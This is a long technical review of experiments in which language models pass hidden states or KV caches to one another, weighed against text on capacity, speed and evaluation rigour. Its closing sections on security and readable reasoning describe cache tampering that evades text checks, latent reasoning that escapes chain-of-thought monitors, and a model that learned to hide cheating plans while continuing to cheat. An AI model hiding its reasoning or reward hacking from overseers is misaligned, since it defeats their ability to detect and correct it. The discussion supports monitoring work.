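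The comparison with text is also uneven because the receiver was trained to read the vectors, including on science questions, but not to read drafts as text. On MMLU-Redux, it lost 9.0% of the sender's correct answers with text and 2.8% with vectors. This could show that vectors are a better medium, or only that a small model is bad at using drafts it wasn't trained to read.

Tests are more informative when each model holds different evidence, because the sender's answer alone is often not enough. Wu and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and randomly divided the relevant passages between the models. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for some of the pairs.

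| Sender, receiver and test | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Draft as text | Right message | Mismatched message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B, HotpotQA | 32.3% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.5% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 39.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 42.7% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 45.1% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen2.5-0.5B, HotpotQA | 32.3% | 11.9% | 13.2% | 21.9% | 14.5% |

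In the first row, the pair did better than either model alone, so the receiver must have combined the message with something of its own. This happened in seven of the 14 combinations. The pairing gain is not enough on its own. In the last row it is 7.4 points, but the receiver would have done 10.4 points better without any message. Over all 14 combinations, the pairing gain averaged 13.49 points and the system gain only 2.51.

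### When the receiver needs nothing from the sender

A channel may carry content even if its pairing gain is near zero, since the receiver may not need that content. Two audits of LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model pass on their caches, show how much this matters.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, split the system gain into the part that remains when the message comes from another question and the pairing gain, which depends on content from the current question. They averaged the results of four mismatched messages for each question.

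| Test and model | Questions | System gain | Kept with mismatched messages | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, more than half of the 15-point gain did not depend on the problem the sender had worked on. But the samples are small. The 15 points are nine problems out of 60 in a single run, and the 6.67 points from content are equivalent to four problems, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 12.50 points. On GSM8K, receiving a message of any kind lowered the same model's score by about six points and the right content restored most of them, which shows that the total change can hide opposite effects.

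Zhang and Emu also tested self-generated messages. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the sender's message was 5.17 points better than a mismatched one but 2.00 points worse than one the receiver had produced itself, though the 2.00-point difference could be chance. The content was useful, but a separate agent was probably not needed to produce it. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message was 10 points better than a self-generated one but only 1.88 points better than a mismatched one. This would mean that a message about the wrong problem helped more than the receiver's own message about the right one. That is hard to explain, and the result is based on only 40 problems.

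Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions per test and repeated each test with five random seeds. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with both the right caches and mismatched ones. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 models and ordinary benchmarks, they showed that the pairing gain was within 2.8 points of zero. The LatentMAS paper had reported an average improvement over text of 2.8 points. The right cache had a clear advantage only for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where it raised the score by 1.52 points. This is in the same direction as Zhang and Emu's result but much smaller.

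The letter-and-sentence problem occurred in practice on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% without a cache, 74.8% with a mismatched one and 75.2% with the right one. The scorer could not read 554 of the model's 2,500 answers without a cache because of their format, compared with 34 with the right cache. Part of the 11-point improvement therefore came from better formatting.

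Cheng and colleagues then tested the receiver on questions for which it needed the sender's information. The sender read four facts linking made-up names to made-up signal words, and the receiver had to say which name belonged to a given word. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The table shows averages over three runs for three systems, including KVComm, which relays the cache of only some layers between copies of a model.

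| System | Right message | Mismatched message | Message without the relevant facts | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 11% | 24% | 100% |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B | 32% | 23% | 24% | 100% |
| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23% | 23% | 21% | 100% |

The LatentMAS channel now transmitted every fact, although it had shown no pairing gain on GSM8K with the same model. With mismatched messages, the receiver did worse than guessing because about 64% of its answers were correct for the other question's facts. The channel had worked all along, but its effect didn't appear on ordinary benchmarks because both copies had read the same question and the receiver could solve it alone.

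Cache-to-Cache transferred no detectable information even when the receiver needed it, and the result was the same when the facts came in short paragraphs. This is the most direct evidence against it as a way to pass on new information. But the method was designed for models that read the same question, and its main results do not include this pair of models.

Another way to make the sender necessary is to remove the answer from the receiver's text. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, gave the sender a full passage and the receiver the same passage with a blank in place of the answer. The receiver, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 18% of the questions with the blank and 66.5% with the full passage, so where its score with a message falls between these two shows how much of the missing information the message supplies. In one test, they replaced the receiver's correct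 keys with the most similar ones it had computed on other texts. The replacements had a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the correct keys, but accuracy was zero, so high similarity again did not make them usable.

Their attempts to share states from GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model from a different family, never scored higher than the blank. But they used only one sender and a simple fixed map, and HeteroFold did much better across families with maps adjusted to the receiver's attention.

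### What training achieves with a constant message

Testing with a mismatched message can also overstate how much the message's content matters. A receiver that has learned to rely on messages may be misled by a wrong one, and so do worse than if it had learned to manage without them. The fair comparison is with a receiver that had the same training but got a constant message throughout.

*LatComm* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this baseline. A frozen model, the sender, reads a document once, without seeing any question, and trained layers compress its hidden states into a fixed-size packet. A second frozen model, the receiver, reads the packet through additional trained layers whenever it answers a question about the document. For the baseline, Lin and colleagues averaged the packets of 2,048 training texts and trained the receiver's reading layers with that average as the only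 packet. The table shows average accuracy with Qwen3.5-4B as the sender and Qwen3.5-0.8B as the receiver.

| What the receiver gets with the question | 12 datasets used in training | 3 new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| Another document's packet | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| The constant packet, with its own training | 60.3% | 43.4% |
| The right packet | 65.4% | 49.8% |
| The full document as text, without training | 51.4% | 65.1% |

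On the familiar datasets, the right packet was about 20 points better than a mismatched one but only 5 points better than the constant one. Training with no information about the document therefore provided about 80% of the system's gain. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short description. The constant packet raised accuracy from 28.9% to 68.9%, although the receiver never saw the description, and the right packet raised it only to 73.5%. The receiver had apparently learned what correct endings tend to look like.

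The remaining 5 points are good evidence that some information passed between the models. The advantage over the constant packet was between 3.5 and 5.6 points for all six pairs, including three whose models come from different families. Most of these results come from one training run, but repeating part of the training three times for the main pair changed the average by less than half a point. The advantage was slightly larger on the new datasets, at 6.4 points, although the receiver did far better there when it read the document as text. The sender's ability mattered little. Accuracy was 64.9% with Qwen3.5-0.8B as both sender and receiver, and 65.8% with a 9-billion-parameter sender.

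Wu and colleagues trained a version of Draft-KV that sent the question's entries instead of the draft's. Its receiver made almost no use of the content, yet it scored 6.14 points higher on MMLU-Redux and 9.73 points higher on ARC-Challenge than the receiver alone. Sending the draft's entries raised the scores by 27.62 and 43.43 points, so training alone probably explains less than a quarter of those gains. This comparison is a rough substitute for training Draft-KV with a constant message, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

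### Changing one fact in the message

If a receiver uses a message, changing a fact in it should change the receiver's answer in a predictable way. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which start from a text of blanks and revise it over many passes instead of writing one token after another. Two agents based on the same frozen model worked on separate texts and exchanged messages of four vectors, each with 128 numbers. The researchers trained a small adapter for each task.

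| Task | Model | No message | Mismatched message | Right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts divided between the agents | Tiny-A2D | 8.6% | 9.3% | 72.9% |
| Looking up a code in the other agent's table | Dream-7B | 9.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Science questions (QASC) with divided evidence | Dream-7B | 72.6% | 46.8% | 80.8% |

When the researchers changed the relevant fact in the sender's text, the receiver gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9% of cases with Tiny-A2D and in all cases on the code task. A general improvement in format or confidence could not have produced those answers. On QASC, the pairing gain of 34.0 points again overstates the benefit, because the system gain was only 8.2 points and the remaining 25.8 came from the harm done by wrong messages.

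The timing of the exchange also mattered. On QASC, a single message just before the final decision gave 87.8%, better than four exchanges along the way. On the code task, a single late message gave only 10.8%, because the agent with the table first has to learn which code the other agent needs. A test may therefore fail because the message came at the wrong time.

These results do not show that the agents can exchange anything they have computed. For Dream-7B, training explicitly encouraged the messages to preserve the requested position, the code or the answer option, so an adapter could succeed by sending little more than a label. Using an adapter on a different task brought no detectable benefit. The experiments have no constant-message baseline and no comparison with sending text. The agents also did not come from separate training runs.

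### A checklist for claims of exchange

None of these studies reports all of the following checks. The more of them a study passes, the more convincing its claim that two models have exchanged internal states.

1. **The receiver needs the message.** Give the sender a fact that the receiver cannot see or work out. Report the receiver's accuracy without the fact and with the fact as text, so that readers know how much there was to gain.
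2. **The right message beats a mismatched one.** Use the same questions and the same trained adapter, and report both the system gain and the pairing gain. If the pairing gain is much larger, wrong messages are doing harm.
3. **It also beats a constant message.** Train a second adapter on the same data with one fixed message. Without this baseline, the effect of training remains unknown.
4. **The answer follows the content.** Change one fact in the sender's input and check whether the receiver gives the answer that fits the new fact. Use names or numbers that did not occur as answers in the adapter's training.
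5. **The receiver does more than copy.** Compare it with the sender alone and with a receiver that gets the sender's answer as text. Divide the evidence so that neither model can answer without the other.
6. **A different model is necessary.** Replace the sender with a copy of the receiver. If accuracy stays the same, the experiment is not evidence that two different models have combined what they know.
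7. **The connection works on new tasks.** Test it on kinds of questions that were not part of the adapter's training.
8. **The sample is large enough.** If changing the message affects whether the answer is correct on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the pairing gain is about √(0.1/n) for n questions. That is 4 percentage points with 60 questions and 1 point with 1,000, so a gain of 2 points on a small test means very little.

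## Choosing between internal states and text

Even a connection that passes all these checks has to compete with text, which two language models can exchange without an adapter. Internal states can store far more information than words, which is the usual argument for exchanging them, but a receiver can use only a small part of it. Their more reliable advantage is speed, which depends as much on the data network between the models as on the models.

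### How much one vector can hold

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Choosing one token conveys at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17. At 16 bits per number, a hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, enough in theory to store about 3,860 tokens.

Both figures are too high as measures of information. A token in ordinary text conveys much less than 17 bits, because the reader can partly predict it. After "The capital of France is", the word "Paris" adds almost nothing. As for the hidden state, if changing the last bit of one of its numbers makes no difference to the receiver, that bit cannot carry a message. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of software tools into vectors for an AI agent, therefore puts the capacity of m vectors at

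m · d_eff · log₂ B bits,

where d_eff is the effective number of coordinates and B the number of distinguishable values for each. With 500 such coordinates and four values each, a vector could convey 1,000 bits, however much memory it took up. Even this is an upper limit, because the sender also has to encode the information well and the receiver has to make use of it.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They placed the vector in front of a text and trained only the vector, not the model. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, each from the vector and the correct tokens before it. Every text needed its own training run. The last column of the table shows how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about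 a text, in bits.

| Model | Book excerpts | Random words | Information gained, book excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens | 396 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 139 tokens | 793 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,120 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,866 bits |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the usable information was about 7% of the vector's storage size. With random words, the vector held half as many tokens but nearly as much information (4,541 bits), so the limit is on information rather than the number of tokens. The model could predict so much of the book excerpts by itself that it needed only about 3 bits per token from the vector.

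Capacity also depends on the model that reads the vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have the same width, but the newer Llama model recovered more than three times as much text.

The experiment shows how much text a receiver can recover from a vector tailored to it, not how much a sender's ordinary hidden states contain. Kuratov and colleagues note that existing encoders, which compute their vectors by reading the text, typically compress it no more than tenfold without loss. A language model uses its hidden states to predict what comes next, so they are even less likely to preserve the exact text. Reciting a text also doesn't show that the receiver can reason about it.

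### How much of a cache is redundant

A single vector may hold too little, but a KV cache often takes up more space than its content requires. *ARC-KV* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces caches to about 5% of their size. A small trained network picks the most useful entries to keep, and the method moves their keys towards those of similar entries that it drops. It then computes new values to bring the attention output closer to that of the full cache. When 5% of the entries were kept without these adjustments, the attention output had an average error of 88%. Adjusting the keys and values reduced the error to 32%.

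The table shows results on QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long articles, and RULER, where the model has to produce exact strings from the text.

| Model | QuALITY, full cache | QuALITY, 5% | RULER, full cache | RULER, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 96.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4% | 50.3% | 97.6% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.1% | 68.5% | 97.3% | 39.5% |

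A small cache can therefore preserve most of what a model needs to answer questions about an article, but it loses many of the exact words. With 20% of the cache, Llama scored 95.2% on RULER, almost as well as with all of it. (For Gemma, the percentages apply only to the eight layers that attend to the whole text.)

Compression also takes time. Reducing one article's cache to 5% of its original size took 32 seconds, while DroidSpeak measured 4 seconds for the same Llama model to read 40,000 tokens from scratch. Compression makes sense for a document that many requests will reuse, but not for a message that one receiver reads once.

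### The cost of sending a cache

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every key or value consists of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for one token takes up

32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes.

The second-to-last factor counts the key and the value that each head stores. *ObjectCache* (2026), a study of cache storage, gives an equivalent figure of 4,096 bytes per layer. The model's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token in English, so a token takes up about 4 bytes as text. The cache is therefore about 33,000 times as large as the text. The table compares the two for 1,000 tokens, ignoring all delays except the transfer itself.

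| What the sender transmits | Size | Wi-Fi, 300 megabits per second | Link inside a server, 450 gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 kilobytes | 0.1 milliseconds | under 0.001 milliseconds |
| One hidden state per token | 8 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 milliseconds |
| The whole cache | 131 megabytes | 3.5 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |

Liu gives the condition under which sending states is faster than sending text:

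time saved > setup time + S/B + conversion time + insertion time,

where S is the size of the message and B the bandwidth. Conversion can be quick. In XKV, the adapter from Liu and colleagues, it took an average of 5.8 milliseconds out of 168 for the whole exchange. The time saved depends mainly on whether the sender would otherwise have to write something.

If the text already exists, as with a document, sending the cache only saves the receiver from reading the text. At the speed measured for DroidSpeak, reading 1,000 tokens takes about 0.1 seconds. To break even, the network would have to deliver the 131-megabyte cache in that time, which requires 1.3 gigabytes per second, about 35 times the speed of the Wi-Fi connection. The break-even bandwidth is the cache size per token multiplied by the number of tokens the receiver reads per second, so it doesn't depend on the length of the text.

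Ibrahim (2026), in *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU*, uses this formula to explain a failure in a commercial service. The service ran copies of the model GLM-5.3, which fetched finished caches from a shared store. One server read 52,200 tokens per second, and each token's cache took up 48.4 kilobytes, so the store had to deliver more than 2.53 gigabytes per second, but it delivered at most 1.71. Loading the cache for a prompt of about 16,000 tokens took 0.88 seconds, while recomputing it took 0.31.

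Spreading the store over eight instances raised the bandwidth to 10.76 gigabytes per second, but every load still had a fixed delay of about 0.33 seconds. For prompts under 17,000 tokens, the server could therefore recompute the cache faster than load it, whatever the bandwidth. Loading was still useful under heavy traffic, because it left the graphics cards free for other requests.

Faster hardware for running models can thus make text more attractive. Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy*, found the same tendency in simulations of robots and drones that communicate by radio. Better connections and larger groups favored caches, while more computing power in the agent that combined the reports favored text. The agents wrote their messages whether they sent text or caches, so caches could save only reading time.

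Skipping the written message can save much more time. A model that writes 100 tokens per second takes 10 seconds to write a message of 1,000 tokens. If the sender can convey the same content with the cache of a 1,000-token document it has read, sending that cache over Wi-Fi takes only 3.5 seconds. The cache of a 10,000-token document takes 35 seconds to send, so the written message is faster. Between graphics cards in one server, sending this larger cache takes 3 milliseconds.

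Experiments that report large speed gains usually run on fast local hardware and compare sending internal states with writing messages. In *Think Before You Speak*, merging the caches of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B let the receiver begin its answer 12.2 times as fast as when the sender first wrote a hint of up to 256 tokens. The advantage would be smaller if the sender wrote only one word.

Caches may become easier to send as model designs change. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast models produce cache data while reading prompts of 32,000 tokens. On one server, MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention in every layer, produced about 60 gigabits per second. MiMo-V2-Flash, in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens, produced 4.7 gigabits per second. A model like MiMo-V2-Flash could read long prompts in one data centre and generate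 the answers in another. In a case study, this raised throughput by 54% over a conventional system, or by about 15% at equal cost. Both data centres used the same model, so the caches needed no translation.

### Selecting what to send

A receiver also needs room in its context for what it is sent. If three agents each read 40,000 tokens and send their whole caches, the receiver has to handle 120,000 tokens of context, so dividing the documents among agents gains little. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of Qwen 3 8B that answered questions from several Wikipedia articles. Sending full caches left the receiver too little room to answer any of the questions.

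In CacheBack, the receiver's question determines what each sender transmits. The sender adds the question to the end of what it has read, measures how much attention each earlier token receives from the question, and sends only the highest-scoring tokens. With a quarter of the tokens, the receiver answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.7% when the senders wrote reports in response to the same question. With 50 tasks running at once, the median time to an answer fell from 612 to 192 seconds. At a stronger compression of 16 to 1, selecting tokens with an unrelated question instead reduced accuracy from 46% to 23%.

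Most of the message could have been text, so this is a less clear win for internal states than it looks. CacheBack sends one vector per selected token, and the receiver computes its own cache from these vectors. Rossi and colleagues found that replacing the vectors with token numbers wherever possible made the messages 75 times smaller. For the messages to shrink that much, roughly 99% of the vectors must have stood for ordinary tokens the sender had read. The rest were latent thoughts, which have no token numbers.

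CacheBack's advantage may therefore come largely from copying passages instead of composing a report. The sender's internal states are still useful for finding the passages, but the sender could then forward those passages as text, which a different model could also read. The time saved also depends on the work. An agent that spends an hour editing and testing a program before returning two sentences saves almost no time by sending them faster.

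### What text does better

Any language model can read text, including future models. A cache works only with the model that produced it, models with a suitable adapter, and perhaps closely related models. Text has the greatest advantage in long-term storage. A billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes as text and 131 terabytes as Llama 3.1 8B caches, and the caches may become useless when a new model replaces the old one. Text also lets an agent quote one sentence, correct one name or forward part of a message to someone else.

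Models can exchange text without access to each other's internals. Liu recommends text when models belong to different organisations or when people need to review the exchange, and prefers internal states when agents are closely connected and no user has to see their intermediate messages. Current standards for agents fit this division. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models with tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 for communication between agents. Their 2025 versions mainly carry text, structured data and files, and neither defines a format for hidden states or caches. A developer could attach a cache as a file, but the receiver would also have to know which weights, layers and token positions it came from.

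Internal states are also harder to secure than text. An outdated or manipulated cache can affect a receiver's later answers without leaving anything readable in its log. Liu cites experiments in which checks of the visible text failed to detect tampering with caches. Text can contain malicious instructions too, but a person or a filter can at least inspect them.

Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the states and binding the two cryptographically. This would reveal whether anyone had changed the message on the way, but not whether the statement describes the states accurately, so a sender could still attach a harmless summary to a harmful cache.

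### Keeping reasoning readable

Supervisors can also use text to monitor an AI system. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that leads to an answer, and another model or a person can check it for signs of misconduct. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. They urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it, and warned that models that reason in vectors might not need to write down their reasoning.

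*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides readability into two requirements. Legibility means a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage means the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Agents that pass latent thoughts to one another fail both, even if the last agent writes a clear answer.

Passing the cache of an ordinary document is less of a problem because a supervisor can keep the document and read it. The supervisor can also use a copy of the model to rebuild the cache from the text and check that it matches the one that was passed. Latent thoughts are more concerning because the reasoning was never put into words, so the supervisor has no text to read or check against.

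Researchers have some ways to read latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares the monitoring of written and latent reasoning. It describes work in which probes detected misaligned reasoning in the vectors of a deliberately corrupted model whose output looked acceptable. Other methods translate vectors back into words, but in mathematics they have recovered only some of the intermediate steps. LatentMAS can write text alongside its latent thoughts for inspection, but this reduces the time it saves, and the text may not cover everything in the vectors.

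Written reasoning can also be misleading. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that penalising a model when its chain of thought showed plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and keep cheating. Readable text is therefore imperfect evidence, but it is the easiest kind for supervisors to check. Replacing it with vectors removes that evidence, often for a gain in speed that users may not need. This does not seem worthwhile at present for messages that contain plans or decisions.

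### One system or many

If internal states turn out to be much better than text for some work, copies of one model will have an advantage over groups of different models, which have to use text or maintain translators. Copies can also pool what they learn, as Hinton pointed out.

Dwarkesh Patel argued in the 2025 essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* that such advantages could blur the boundaries between AI systems. He imagines a company run by copies of one model that send out specialised versions of themselves, absorb what those versions learn and communicate through internal states with almost no misunderstanding. Firms exist partly because coordinating work inside them is cheaper than buying it on a market. If AI makes internal coordination much cheaper, firms could grow far larger, and a few systems might do work that now takes many organisations.

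The same essay gives a reason why this growth would be limited. A very large organisation can keep pursuing plans that no longer fit the world, and outside competition corrects such mistakes more reliably than internal review does. A group of copies may be especially vulnerable because they tend to share blind spots, and exchanging states faster does not remove an error they all make.

The technical results also give reasons to doubt that copies would merge into one system. In the CacheBack experiment, three copies could not combine everything they had read because the receiver had no room for it. They had to select what to pass on, as people do when they report to a colleague. More memory would raise this limit, but each copy could then read more too.

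Copies of a model may also have reasons to keep information from each other when they work for different people. Suppose a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate a price. The seller's agent could send its cache to the buyer's agent without an adapter, but the cache might contain the lowest price the seller would accept. Rossi and colleagues warn that latent messages offer no guarantee of confidentiality, because they come from the sender's private context. With text, the seller's agent can state an offer and leave out the rest.

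If growing similarity between models makes it easier to build adapters that translate their internal states, a group of different models could work together almost as closely as copies of one model. This would connect more systems, but it would also weaken one reason for using a single model everywhere. Dai and colleagues plan for such mixed groups, in which specialised agents choose between text and caches for each connection. The caches still have to come from compatible models. An adapter between two companies' models would also need both owners' consent, so ownership may determine which systems share internal states before similarity does.
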